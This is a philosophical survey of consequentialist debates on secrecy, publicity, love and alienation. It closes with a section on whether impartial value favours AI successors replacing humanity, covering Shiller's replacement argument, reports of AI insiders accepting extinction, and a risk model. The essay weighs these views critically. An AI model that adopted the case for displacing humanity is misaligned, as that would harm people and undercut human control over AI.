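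De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick. They think consequentialism implies that people should sometimes do in secret what they should not do or recommend openly. *Publicity in morality* notes that they also accept strong consequentialist reasons for supporting openness about ethics in most circumstances. One is that other people need to be able to trust what a consequentialist tells them. The blog post *Singer and the Noble Lie* voices a suspicion that Singer recommends giving a modest 10 per cent of income to charity because stating what utilitarianism really demands would put people off. This is only a suspicion, and someone could openly recommend a modest target because more people will meet it. But a philosopher who has defended esoteric morality cannot easily dispel such doubts by denying them.

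The more theoretical objection is that a moral theory must be one that people can openly share. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes three versions of this demand. The weakest rules out theories that could ever require everyone not to accept them, and a stronger version rules out theories that could require even one person not to accept them. The strongest comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people choosing principles of justice should assume that everyone will know the principles and know that everyone else accepts them. Rawls thought this condition reasonable but did not claim that it followed from the meaning of "morality". The philosopher Kurt Baier went further and called "esoteric morality" a contradiction in terms.

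Railton replies that a publicity condition begs the question. Teaching or adopting a moral theory is an act, and a consequentialist judges every act by its effects. The condition would exempt these acts from that test, which amounts to assuming that consequentialism is false. He adds that insisting on promoting a way of making decisions regardless of the results would be strangely remote from human concerns.

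He also considers the complaint that an esoteric theory could lead some people to manipulate others. He replies that any theory could do this, since a demon might increase the amount of manipulation in the world whenever people followed Kant's principles. This answer is less satisfactory. Following Kant's principles would then cause manipulation, but the manipulation would still be wrong according to those principles, whereas an esoteric consequentialist thinks she is right to manipulate people if it does the most good. She has to defend that opinion directly, by saying that the manipulation is worth it.

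Eggleston argues that nearly every theory fails even the weakest version of the condition. Suppose a woman must either tell a lie or do something that will cause every rational being to stop accepting Kant's moral theory. If Kant's theory forbids the lie, it requires her to end all acceptance of the theory. One can construct a similar case for any theory that requires people to prevent disasters when they can do so with little sacrifice. A theory passes only if it makes preserving its own acceptance a higher duty than any other, including the duty not to kill innocent people, and it would be absurd to demand that of a theory.

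Williams had two further arguments. The first, which Eggleston quotes, is that people should not believe utilitarianism whether or not it is true. If it is true, it is probably better that they don't believe it, and if it is false, it is certainly better that they don't. Eggleston points out that "better" changes its meaning between the two cases. In the first it means that people will do more good, and in the second that they will avoid a mistake.

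Williams also claimed that a wholly self-effacing consequentialism "determines nothing of how thought in the world is conducted" and would no longer be effective. Parfit finds this puzzling, because consequentialism makes the quite specific demand that people have whatever thoughts and motives would be best. If people once believed it and changed their beliefs because of it, then their present beliefs, and the good that comes of them, are its effects. That is true, but it answers only part of the complaint. Williams was right that consequentialism would stop guiding people's new decisions once they no longer believed it, though this does not make it false.

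Cholbi looks for an objection that a consequentialist could not dismiss as question-begging. Every moral theory imposes burdens on people, and he argues that nobody can judge whether those burdens are reasonable without consulting the people who bear them. Someone without children, for instance, cannot fully know what it is like to have them, and so cannot tell how heavily a rule about parents would burden Nora. Her opinion may be mistaken, but it is evidence the guardians need. Cholbi thinks that the parts of a moral theory must be accepted or rejected together, so the whole theory must be open to scrutiny by everyone who must live under it.

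This is a good reason to distrust guardians who never ask anyone anything. But they could presumably ask Nora how hard she finds it to leave her daughter, and not tell Nora why they want to know. If Cholbi means that Nora must also accept the theory's reason for imposing the burden, the consequentialist will ask why her acceptance should matter, except as evidence of how heavy the burden is.

### Is morality discovered or made?

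Parfit thought that whether a moral theory must be public depends on what kind of thing morality is. If moral theories can be straightforwardly true, as theories about the stars can, then the bad effects of believing one do not show that it is false. But some philosophers regard morality as a social product, consisting of rules that people have made or would agree on under ideal conditions. On this view a moral theory has to be public, because people can hardly agree to live by a rule that most of them must never hear about. Parfit said that deciding between these views would take at least a book, and he left the question open because he did not believe that consequentialism was in fact self-effacing.

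Chappell explains in *Parfit's Ethics* that Parfit thought some things matter objectively. He thought, for example, that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and that a person who does not care about it is making a mistake. If morality rests on facts of this kind, Martha's hypnotist can change her beliefs about suffering without changing how much it matters.

In his review of *Reasons and Persons*, Adams accepts the publicity condition but rejects this way of dividing the two sides. He argues that when we call something morally wrong, we partly mean that people ought in general to discourage it publicly as wrong. Statements in nuclear physics have no such meaning, so they can be true even when publishing them would be too dangerous. But it can be straightforwardly true that people ought to discourage something, so someone who thinks that morality is discovered can hold that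 part of what we discover is which acts people should publicly condemn. For Adams, if consequentialism is self-effacing, that is a reason to think it is not really a theory of moral right and wrong.

Adams's version of the condition is more plausible than the ones Eggleston attacks. It requires only that people should condemn wrong acts *in general*, and Adams allows that it might occasionally be right to lie about moral principles. So the woman whose honesty would end Kantianism is not a problem for him. Consequentialism isn't a problem for him either, if Parfit is right that it would seldom be better for people not to believe it.

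But Adams's account leaves open how we should decide which acts to condemn. A consequentialist will say that this, too, depends on the effects of condemning them. Sidgwick noticed that it may be best for one person to do something and for everybody else to blame him for it. On Adams's account, a consequentialist would have to call that act wrong while thinking that the person had most reason to do it. She would then hold something close to the conscience utilitarianism that Adams once preferred, together with a separate opinion about which acts are best.

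She could accept that. As the philosopher Samuel Scheffler observes in a passage that Eggleston quotes, even if morality is public by definition, we can still ask whether consequentialist principles or moral ones are better. Railton's valoric utilitarianism is already framed mainly in terms of better and worse. If Adams is right about the word "wrong", Martha can say that missing her appointment with the hypnotist would be wrong only if people ought in general to condemn such things, but she can still say that it would be better if she went.

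## Does love survive being justified by its good effects?

If Martha went through with her hypnosis, she could love her friends without knowing that her love was supposed to do good. Juan and Nora, however, know how their love is justified. Juan can tell anyone who asks why the world is better for having marriages like his, and Nora has worked out why parents should look after their own children first. They avoid the dangers of forgetting, but they must keep loving people while believing that only the good effects of love ultimately justify it. Several critics think this belief spoils the love, though they disagree about how.

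### A split between reasons and motives

*The Alienation Objection* adapts an example from Michael Stocker. A man visits a friend in hospital, and the friend thanks him for his concern. The visitor replies that he did not come out of personal concern. He had calculated that he could do more good by cheering his friend up, because the soup kitchen already had enough staff that day.

A utilitarian who visits a friend would plainly be a better friend if he came out of affection rather than to add to the general good. But Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argued that this would only replace one problem with another. Stocker thought it desirable for people's motives and values to match. Those of a utilitarian who visits out of affection do not, because he thinks the visit is worth making for the general good but makes it for his friend's sake. If he made them match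 by acting on his theory's reasons, he would lose the friendship. Stocker concluded that modern ethical theories offer people either a divided mind or a life without much that is valuable.

Stocker called this division "schizophrenia", which makes it sound worse than it is. Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, points out that Stocker meant a lack of harmony, not two personalities fighting for control. Woodcock thinks the split is a real burden, but not a mental disorder or a refutation of the theories that produce it. Admirers of the virtues have to live with it too. Someone who declined praise because modesty is a virtue would not be very modest, so a modest person cannot be thinking about what makes modesty valuable. Woodcock also notes that Stocker himself later accepted limiting conditions on what people do for their friends. Juan's readiness to change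 his life if he thought it indefensible is a similar condition.

A person can live with the split, then, but it would be better not to have it. Chappell's proposal, which *The Alienation Objection* calls the *subsumption strategy*, would remove it. If overall well-being matters only because each individual matters, a visitor who comes to cheer up his friend is acting on the same reason that makes the visit good. He needs to think about the general good only when he cannot care about people individually, as with billions of strangers.

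The article suggests that someone who cares far more about his friend than about strangers may care too little about the strangers, rather than too much about his friend. We pay close attention to people we know and largely ignore everyone else, and we generally appreciate the value of things better when we pay attention to them. So the right amount of concern for anybody is probably closer to what we now feel for our friends than to what we feel for strangers.

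This removes any suggestion that utilitarians should care less about the people they love, but those people still get no extra weight. If a children's nurse learned to love every patient as much as her own son, and he and another patient both needed her, the fact that he was her son would make no difference.

The strategy does not cover hobbies and sports either, since for most utilitarians these are only means to happiness or companionship. A keen player who kept this in mind might lose interest in the game. The article recommends Railton's approach in such cases, and on its view there is no deep error in regarding a hobby as merely useful. That is easy to accept about stamp collecting, but harder about work or a cause to which someone has devoted her life.

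### Giving friends extra weight

Some philosophers supply the missing weight by changing the account of value. They hold that an outcome can be better relative to one person than relative to another. Suppose you can give your friend 6 units of benefit or a stranger 10, and that a friend's welfare counts double relative to you. Helping your friend is then worth 12 and helping the stranger 10, so you should help your friend. Someone who is friends with the stranger but not with your friend should help the stranger.

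*Value and Friendship* (2014) combines this idea with an account on which friendship consists of appropriate attitudes to the good and bad things in a friend's life, and these attitudes have less value than the things themselves. The account explains why it would be wrong to betray a friend to bring about more friendships among other people. The harm to your friend counts for more, relative to you, than a similar harm to a stranger. The new friendships count for less because they consist of attitudes.

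Such a view may well give the right verdicts, but Baker and Maguire doubt that consequentialism accounts for them, because impartial value does not supply the extra weight. That weight comes from what they call the "moral distance" between people, which itself needs explaining. If moral distance depended on how much people actually cared, a father who neglected his son would have little reason to start looking after him. A consequentialist could say that it depends on how much people ought to care, and that they ought to care in whatever way has the best effects. But Baker and Maguire think that if she is going to justify caring by its effects, she might as well do so directly, as Railton and Hare do, and leave relative value out of it.

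### Keeping the justification in its place

Juan says that he visits Linda because he loves her. He also thinks that devotion like his needs a moral justification, and that the good it does provides one. According to the *collapse objection*, this justification changes his everyday motive, so that he is really visiting her because his devotion does good. Williams doubted that anyone could combine a loving view of a person with an impartial view of love, but the collapse objection would apply even to someone who found this easy.

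Baker and Maguire are optimistic that consequentialists can answer this objection. They draw on John Rawls's early article *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), which distinguishes between justifying a practice and justifying an action that falls under it. Rawls imagines a boy asking his father why a certain man went to jail yesterday. The father answers that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, his father says that it protects good people from bad people and lets everyone sleep in peace. The two answers do not compete, because a judge considers what the man did, while a legislator considers the future effects of having such laws. Nobody would say that the judge's real reason for sentencing this particular man was to help the public sleep.

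Rawls used the distinction to defend utilitarians against the charge that they would punish the innocent. He imagined an institution called "telishment", in which senior officials may arrange to convict an innocent man during a crime wave if they think this would benefit society. It would be hard to keep any check on the officials. People would not know whether a convicted man was guilty or whether to pity him, and they would wonder if it might happen to them. An institution that allowed such convictions would almost certainly not do good, even if one secret conviction might seem to.

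The same reasoning applies to friendship. If friendship were otherwise unchanged, but anyone could drop a friend as soon as he saw a chance to do slightly more good elsewhere, people would be as anxious about their friends as the citizens in Rawls's example are about their courts. They would also miss much of what makes friendship worth having. A consequentialist therefore has good reason to prefer the ordinary practice, in which "he's my friend" is reason enough for a visit.

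Baker and Maguire add that people keep different kinds of justification separate all the time. The same woman reasons differently as a teacher, a parent and a friend. They borrow an example from Cocking and Oakley, in which a doctor would keep treating patients only if he earned enough to pay for his passion for opera. While treating a patient, he may still think only of that person's health, and he could be an admirable doctor.

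The levels do sometimes collapse. If a man visits sick friends only because such visits usually do good, he has no reason to go when he can see that this one will not. He is following what Rawls called a summary rule, a record of what has generally turned out best. In chess, by contrast, a player may think the game would be more fun if his bishop could jump over a pawn, but that gives him no reason to make it jump. Rawls's answer works only if Juan's love gives him reasons in something like the way the rules of chess do.

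The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a judge cannot rewrite the law halfway through a trial, while Juan can ask himself on any evening whether his devotion is still for the best. He must be able to ask this occasionally without asking it all the time. Woodcock (2010), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, compares him to a good soldier, who has been trained to be deeply averse to questioning orders but must still recognise the rare order that she ought to question. Woodcock also takes up the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of moral "triggers", which resemble Chappell's background monitor. A driver waiting at a red light does not count the seconds, but she notices when the light has taken much too long to change. If Juan has a trigger like this, what would set it off matters a great deal to Linda.

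### When would you leave?

Cocking and Oakley attribute the problem to a relationship's governing conditions, the conditions under which someone would begin or end it. These partly determine what kind of relationship it is. Two people may greatly enjoy their weekly lunches together, but if either would stop coming as soon as the other changed jobs, they are colleagues rather than friends.

In Cocking and Oakley's main example, as Baker and Maguire describe it, an ambitious philosopher befriends a famous professor to advance his career. His ambition never motivates what he does for the professor from day to day, but he is disposed to give up the friendship if it no longer serves that ambition. Cocking and Oakley think he is not a real friend. His commitment has the same structure as Juan's, with his career in place of the general good.

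Baker and Maguire agree that something is wrong with this friendship, but they think something is right about it too. The philosopher really cares about the professor. If the friendship stopped being useful, he might have to work hard to stop caring, perhaps by spending more time with the deans. And, as Railton had argued, a friendship isn't faulty merely because it has conditions. Most people would end a friendship if they discovered their friend was a serial killer or was sleeping with their spouse.

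Elinor Mason replied to Cocking and Oakley in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?* (1998). She argued that a consequentialist would consider how alienated her relationships would be if she were disposed to end them whenever she could do more good without them. If real friendships are worth having, the consequentialist should have a general disposition in favour of friendship, and Railton's counterfactual condition should apply to this disposition and not to each friend separately.

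As Woodcock explains, Mason thinks human nature is too inflexible for people to have a disposition with many exceptions. A consequentialist would give up friendship only in very unusual circumstances. Mason's example is Sam, who contracts a disease that makes him aggressive, violent and a pathological liar. Sam ought to give up his disposition for friendship because it would no longer do good.

Mason's account protects friendships almost too well. Woodcock quotes an objection from Robert Card, who imagines a friend trying to draw him into crime and drug use. Card may expect to give in and have no hope of helping his friend, but on Mason's account he should end the friendship only if he ought to give up having friends altogether. Woodcock adds the case of a friend with money troubles who wants help embezzling from innocent investors. The person asked should clearly refuse, even if that ends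 the friendship, and can still keep all his other friends.

Matthew Tedesco tried to repair Mason's view by limiting the disposition to relationships with the features that make friendship valuable, such as love and respect. A consequentialist can then end her friendship with the embezzler without calculating anything, because the relationship no longer fits her understanding of friendship. Woodcock doubts that the relationships people need can be sorted this way. A friend who keeps someone from breaking down may also ask him to lie to an employer or conceal an affair, even if the two love and respect each other.

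Woodcock thinks people are more flexible than Mason supposes. Novels and films are full of characters who agonise over whether to betray a friend for something more important, and their agony makes sense only if they could choose either way. A consequentialist should therefore be ready to reconsider a particular friendship occasionally, but not so often that she becomes incapable of commitment. This is reasonable advice, although it makes her friends less secure than Mason wanted them to be, because they have to trust her sense of when the stakes are high enough.

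Baker and Maguire read Mason and Tedesco as adding another level to the theory, so that the consequentialist assesses the general structure that supports her friendships rather than the individual friendships. Cocking and Oakley could object that each friendship still depends on that structure, which in turn depends on its effects. To test this objection, Baker and Maguire change the story of the professor so that he is friends with the philosopher only because he wants everyone to think him generous and gregarious, and each man knows all about the other's reasons. If the two nevertheless care about each other, they sound vicious, but it is less clear that they are alienated from each other.

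If that is right, much of what bothers us about the ambitious philosopher is his selfishness. Baker and Maguire give another example, in which the friendship is conditional but the condition isn't selfish. An epidemiologist, living before long-distance communication, is one of the few people who can treat a rare disease. She and her friend both know that she may have to go abroad indefinitely, at short notice. They will not buy a house together, so they lack one degree of commitment. But they meet a couple of times a month, help each other out, and celebrate or commiserate when there is reason to. This seems to be a real friendship, and her friend might even admire her for being willing to go.

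The example shows that a friendship can depend on the needs of strangers. However, the epidemiologist would leave only to treat people whom hardly anyone else could help. She would be a much more doubtful friend if she were willing to leave for a posting where she could do very slightly more good than at home. Juan's marriage is safe from such small differences only if frequently reconsidering it does more harm than good. Conee (2001), in *Friendship and consequentialism*, argues that consequentialism encourages its reasonable adherents to be "tremendously good friends". They can certainly be good friends, but how good depends on how much it would take to make them leave, which the theory alone does not settle.

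### Becoming a stranger to one's own life

Someone can be a loyal friend and still feel cut off from her own projects. Williams held that many people have "ground projects", which give their lives shape and meaning, and that these people may be harmed if they have to regard their projects as something morality could override.

Baker and Maguire give the example of a man who works on American education policy and is good with numbers. After careful research, he concludes that he would do slightly more good by managing a hedge fund and donating much of his pay to the best education charity. He finds public policy fascinating and finance boring. Suppose his present career does 100 units of good, and the new one would do 106 but make him worse off by 4, for a total of 102. He should then move. His boredom counts against moving, but no more than anyone else's boredom would. In another case, a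 woman whose main hobby is chess realises that if she took up gardening instead, other people could enjoy the garden. Both would have reason to feel that their lives were no longer quite their own.

Railton answers that people also need some distance from their projects. Many ground projects began in a person's youth, within a particular family, class or culture. Questioning them can be disorienting, but someone who lives by commitments she has never examined loses autonomy. Autonomy doesn't require her to question everything at once or stay detached forever. People can examine a basic part of their lives, decide to keep it, and then live by it wholeheartedly. Conflicts and setbacks make most of us question our commitments more often than we would like.

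He also warns that concern about alienation can favour people who are comfortable as things are. When women began to demand equality at home and at work, they disrupted the ground projects of many men. Some of those men no doubt felt alienated, but the women had already been living with alienation of their own. Looking at one's life from a wider point of view can also add to its meaning. A teacher who comes to believe that her work is worthwhile by anyone's standards may care about it more.

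This is a good defence of self-examination, and Baker and Maguire accept much of it. They agree that thinking critically about one's life requires some alienation, and that morality may require an egoist or a militant racist to change. It may also require the rest of us to give more to the very poor. But it does not follow that people should examine all their commitments by asking only how much impartial good those commitments do. The policy expert could ask whether his work is honest, whether it helps anyone and whether he still believes in it. He would then have all the autonomy Railton wants, and he might keep his job.

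Baker and Maguire raise a further difficulty for Railton's and Parfit's practice of judging commitments, motives and acts separately. In ordinary life these are connected. If Juan ought to be devoted to Linda, that seems to be part of why he ought to want to see her when she is low, and why he ought to go. On the consequentialist view, each of these is a separate question about effects, and the answers may conflict. A commitment can survive a few exceptions, but it is less likely to survive the clear-headed judgement that it never in itself bears on what one ought to want. Railton could reply that people cannot have the devotion without the wishes that go with it. That is true as psychology, but it would not reassure Juan if he had hoped that his devotion was a reason to go.

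### Would the best motives include love?

All these replies assume that impartial value favours something like ordinary love, which may be false. Baker and Maguire point out that loving motives may have better effects than the constant wish to maximise the good, but still not the best effects. They suggest that it will often do more good to abandon one's friends and family in "a cocaine-fueled pursuit of hedge-fund-managed millions" and give the money to the poor. Unlike in the policy expert's case, the difference in value between the options may be large, because the millions might save a great many lives and few marriages do as much good.

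In a related criticism, Hojjat (2019) argues in *Morality and Alienation* that, to succeed, Railton would have to show that avoiding alienation always produces more good in the end, and that he cannot. This asks too much of Railton, who said only that devotion like Juan's may be for the best and accepted that some alienation is worth having. But with only that weaker claim, a consequentialist who loves her family cannot yet be sure that her theory justifies that love.

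The usual reply is that people who try to do without love burn out. Woodcock tests this against the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose co-workers described him as living like a priest or a monk, with very few close relationships. Nader publicly attacked Joan Claybrook, a former member of his group who had joined the government, for giving carmakers more time to install air bags, a delay she thought was necessary to get the rule through at all. He said afterwards that he was working for "the people on the highway", and that friendship came second to saving their lives. When Woodcock was writing, Nader had done this kind of work for more than fifty years and showed no sign of burning out.

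Nader is exceptional, so his example is little evidence of how other people could live. Most people feel that they could not bear a life like his, and Woodcock notes that Nader himself grew up in a stable and caring family. The strongest case for partiality is that children learn to notice other people's needs, and to see why they matter, through close relationships with adults who are committed to them. Without parents like Nora, there might be very few people willing to work for strangers. But this argument does not show how long parents must put their own children first, or that they must do it in the way most parents do now.

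The appeal to good effects supports even less of what people do for their friends. Woodcock thinks close family ties are fairly safe on consequentialist grounds, but that spending a lot of time and money on distant friends is hard to defend while strangers are in desperate need. He is also suspicious of expensive presents, although he sees that they may have a purpose. Anyone can claim to be your friend, and a small sacrifice helps to show who means it. But once everyone makes the sacrifice, people may have to spend more to show the same thing. A consequentialist could therefore reasonably keep her friends but spend less on their presents.

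Even keeping her friends would be harder to justify if she were single and had a talent for making money. But it would be odd if the worth of her friendships depended on her lacking that talent.

### Is one basic principle enough?

Baker and Maguire conclude that *Supreme Consequentialism*, the view that the consequentialist standard is the only ethically fundamental principle, is false. They call a principle *ethically fundamental* if it has real authority over what people ought to do and no other ethical principle explains why. Supreme Consequentialism is false if even one ideal has an authority that does not depend on whether following it has the best effects, and they argue that some ideals of friendship, community and integrity do.

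They do not think that every ideal has such authority. A just person may be alienated from a racist society because she cannot live by its norms, and it is the norms that ought to change. But they think an ethical theory has to accommodate the authority of the best ideals of friendship. Supreme Consequentialism is supposed to be the theory we reach after taking everything into account, so if it conflicts with these ideals, we should keep the ideals and revise the theory.

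They also think that consequentialists have been making concessions without admitting it. With each move from judging acts to judging motives, then general dispositions, then whole social practices, the theory threatens love less, but people also act more on principles that are not consequentialist. Effects may still be important in ethics, as one kind of consideration among others.

A consequentialist can dispute that last argument with Rawls's own example. A legislator who tells judges to consider only guilt leaves many decisions to them, but he keeps his authority to make the law and his reasons for making it. A consequentialist may likewise leave nearly all of daily life to love and loyalty and still think she should do so because of their effects. Railton argued this way against Samuel Scheffler, who had proposed as a basic principle that people need not always do the most good and may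 give special attention to their own projects. According to Railton, such permissions have a firm place in moral practice even if the fundamental theory is fully consequentialist.

The consequentialist can also ask how Baker and Maguire know which ideals have authority. Members of the racist society may feel as sure of their norms as we do of friendship. An obvious way to tell the difference is to point to the damage those norms do, although we could also point to their injustice. She can also start from the idea that everyone's good has an equal claim on us, which Railton presents as the consequentialist's form of respect for persons. That idea is at least as hard to give up as any ideal of friendship, and it is not obvious why consequentialism should yield whenever the two conflict.

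These replies show that Supreme Consequentialism is a coherent position. They do less to answer the complaint, which Nagel made against Hare, that it gives the wrong explanation. Baker and Maguire say that even if ordinary commitments had the best effects, those effects might not be what justifies them. On a theory with more than one basic principle, Linda's need and her life with Juan can directly give him reasons to go to her. Such a theory then needs an account of how much these reasons weigh against a stranger's life, which Baker and Maguire do not offer.

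Woodcock thinks consequentialists should not want an easy answer here. People die needlessly every minute, and he considers it a merit of the theory that anyone who spends money on a friend has to face that fact. Railton's drought-stricken village is a good test. If the villagers asked Juan why he had spent the price of a well on an extra visit to his wife, Linda, he could say that he loves her and that she was unhappy. They would understand, since they have families too. But they might fairly ask why they should go without water because he loves her, and he would owe them an answer that took their good as seriously as hers.

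## Could impartial value recommend attachment to humanity while the worth of AI successors is uncertain?

The villagers had a claim on Juan because their thirst matters as much as Linda's unhappiness. People who want humanity to survive could one day face a similar claim on behalf of machines. Most of them want this partly out of loyalty to their own species, but impartial value gives our species no extra weight. If artificial beings could live as well as we do, or better, a consequentialist has to ask whether humanity should make room for *AI successors*, which would continue a civilisation after humanity has ended or given way.

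Railton, Hare and Parfit defended partial motives with families, friends and careers in mind. Using their arguments to defend loyalty to a whole species against AI successors applies their views in a way they did not propose.

### The case for making way

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once we can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them. He assumes that people will be able to make minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy. Evolution shaped our bodies for survival, not happiness, so human lives probably fall far short of the best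 possible lives.

Shiller bases his main premise on the more familiar case of climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for our own profit, even though this policy would change who is born, so its victims would owe their existence to it. The policy therefore wouldn't make particular people worse off than they would otherwise have been, so Shiller thinks it must be wrong because it chooses a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, we have the same kind of reason to choose a future with much more well-being whenever we would sacrifice little, whoever will live in it. He calls this the Future Beneficence Principle. He adds that nearly every large policy does some distant harm as well as good, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

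If the land and energy that keep one person alive, with a life worth 50 units, could instead support three artificial creatures with lives worth 80 each, the choice would be between 50 units and 240. Under Shiller's proposal, each human generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final human beings would have their artificial descendants for company. He does not defend forcing the change on anyone or asking anyone to die. He calls this gradual replacement the good and decent thing for our species to do, but leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

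He also considers the objection that imperfections give human lives their depth. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections help, and that we don't teach children to waste money so that they will enjoy being solvent later. He tells those who would rather improve human beings that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. If humans add to the world's variety, he suggests keeping a few small communities of them, which is an important concession because humanity would then not be extinct.

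The same reasoning threatens a common argument for slowing AI development. According to that argument, extinction would destroy nearly all the value the future could hold, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay. An asteroid that left no civilisation behind would plainly destroy that value. But AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own, and an impartial consequentialist cannot dismiss its value merely because it would contain no humans. Doing so would seem to rely on a preference for her own species. Killing everyone now alive would be a catastrophe on any view, but delay has drawbacks for the living too, since some of them might die waiting for medicines that AI could have helped to find.

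This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks human extinction obviously means an empty future. But it does not show that AI successors would live well, and a consequentialist who doubts that they would has an impartial reason for delay.

### Being better and seeming better

Much depends on what people can tell about the successors. Three situations are easy to confuse.

- *AI successors would in fact be better.* Impartial value then favours them, whether or not anyone has noticed.
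- *People believe that AI successors would be better.* They may be right, but they may also be making a mistake.
- *People know that AI successors would be better.* Their belief is true and their evidence is good enough to remove reasonable doubt.

If AI successors would be better than humanity but nobody has good evidence of this, people who keep humanity going miss the best outcome, but they don't choose badly. In Parfit's terms, their choice is objectively wrong but subjectively right.

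The belief that AI successors would be better is more troublesome, because people would act on it just as readily if it were false. The indirect case for attachment to humanity is that while people have only this belief to go on, things will probably go better if a strong attachment holds them back. A consequentialist could then want people to have this attachment for the same sort of reason she wants parents to love their children.

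### Do people in AI companies believe it?

The belief would matter most among people who build AI. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) claims a large fraction of them are utilitarians or lean that way, and calls the theory's influence in the industry "a severe insider threat". *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, attributes the article to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks thinks many of those shaping AI have roots in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

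Some of the article's evidence is weak. It lists marriages and a shared house that connect leading figures at Anthropic with founders of effective altruism, but these ties are little evidence of anyone's opinion of extinction. The article concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction, but it warns that they might *risk* it for the sake of a much happier universe. The plainest acceptance of extinction it quotes is from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said it would be OK if humanity were really holding the universe back. But AI Frontiers classes Sutton as an accelerationist, who wants more intelligence in the universe, not as a utilitarian, who wants more well-being.

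The article also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they think it will be fitter to survive. In an earlier post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch wrote that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. He based that estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, so it is an informed impression, but people who confide such a view to him may not be typical of the field.

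Reporters have also found people who would accept AI replacing humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher at one of the major companies told the reporter that he did not mind if humans died out, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. Those who attended did not necessarily agree with the idea of a successor, and one speaker came to argue that AI should remain a tool.

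Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent and said publicly that AI could kill everyone. Someone who welcomed that outcome would be unlikely to warn people about it. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that few people favour replacing humanity with AI, but that those who do are very influential. These reports support the claim that some people in the industry would accept replacement. They are much weaker evidence that those people are utilitarians, or that the view guides any company's decisions.

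### Why a believer should hesitate

Parfit warned that people deceive themselves about the effects of what they want to do. A man who has spent his career and invested his savings in AI has an obvious motive for thinking that his creations deserve to inherit the world. Critch lists other motives, including anger at what humanity has done to other species, love for an AI partner, and a habit of regarding AI systems as our children. Any of these motives could make a person readier to believe that AI successors would have good lives, but none is evidence that they would.

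Shiller warns of a bias in the opposite direction. Creatures who want to go on existing will find his conclusion hard to accept, and he compares their attachment to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, denied that loyalty to humanity is a prejudice of this kind. A consequentialist can accept that nobody is a neutral judge of whether humanity should end without settling that dispute. What she should want people to do about their lack of neutrality depends on how easily they could go wrong and which mistake would be worse.

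People could be wrong about whether the successors have any welfare at all. Shiller thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know we had made artificial minds. He is still optimistic because he thinks that if artificial neurons did the same work as natural ones, and produced the same behaviour in a similar way, they would probably produce the same experiences. This is a good reason to expect feelings in a close copy of a human brain, but a weaker one to expect them in a system that learned to talk from human writing and might describe joy only because people do.

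In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Alexandre Erler replies to Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who had suggested preparing AI successors as insurance in case a pandemic or climate change destroyed humanity. They had allowed that these successors might not be conscious. Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if we finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He doubts that a world of unconscious machines would have much value, even if they kept getting better at science and chess. He also thinks an AI that wiped us out would be unlikely to be a worthy successor. For example, if people had built an AI purely as a tool, and it gave everyone cancer to find a cure sooner, we would have little reason to expect it to have our better qualities.

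Consciousness might not be enough either. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* asks whether AI successors would be distinct individuals and whether they would care about art. A machine that wanted only to make paper clips would study physics because that would help it make them, but it might have no use for music. Shiller can reply that the successors he envisions would have individuality and care about art, because he assumes that people could give them any traits they chose. The builders would still have to get every trait right and know that they had done so.

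Replacing humanity by mistake would also be much harder to correct than keeping it by mistake. A later generation can still make way for AI successors, but if humanity dies out and its successors turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to put things right. So even if AI successors are as likely to be better than us as worse, it doesn't follow that an impartial person should have no preference.

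Waiting would delay the existence of artificial creatures who could have wonderful lives, although a delay of a century in a civilisation that lasts a million years loses only one part in ten thousand of that time. The delay would be worse for people who might die in the meantime of diseases that AI could have cured. Waiting could also be irreversible if humanity destroyed itself before making any successors, the danger that Lavazza and Vilaça wanted to guard against.

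### When would giving way be worth the risk?

As a simple model, suppose humanity can either carry on or give way to AI successors that people judge to be better. Let *p* be the chance that the successors really are better, *G* the gain from giving way if they are, and *L* the loss if they are not, with carrying on counted as zero. Giving way is worthwhile only if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, if *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

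Suppose that giving way to AI successors would produce a gain *G* of 100 if they are good and a loss *L* of 200 if they are unsuitable, and that *p* is the probability that they are good. The loss is larger because unsuitable successors might leave nothing of value, whereas good ones would only improve on a future that was already good. Giving way then has positive expected value only if *p* is above two thirds. If *p* is 0.6, the expected result is 60 − 80 = −20, so attachment to humanity does better. If *p* is 0.8, it is 80 − 40 = 40, and attachment does worse.

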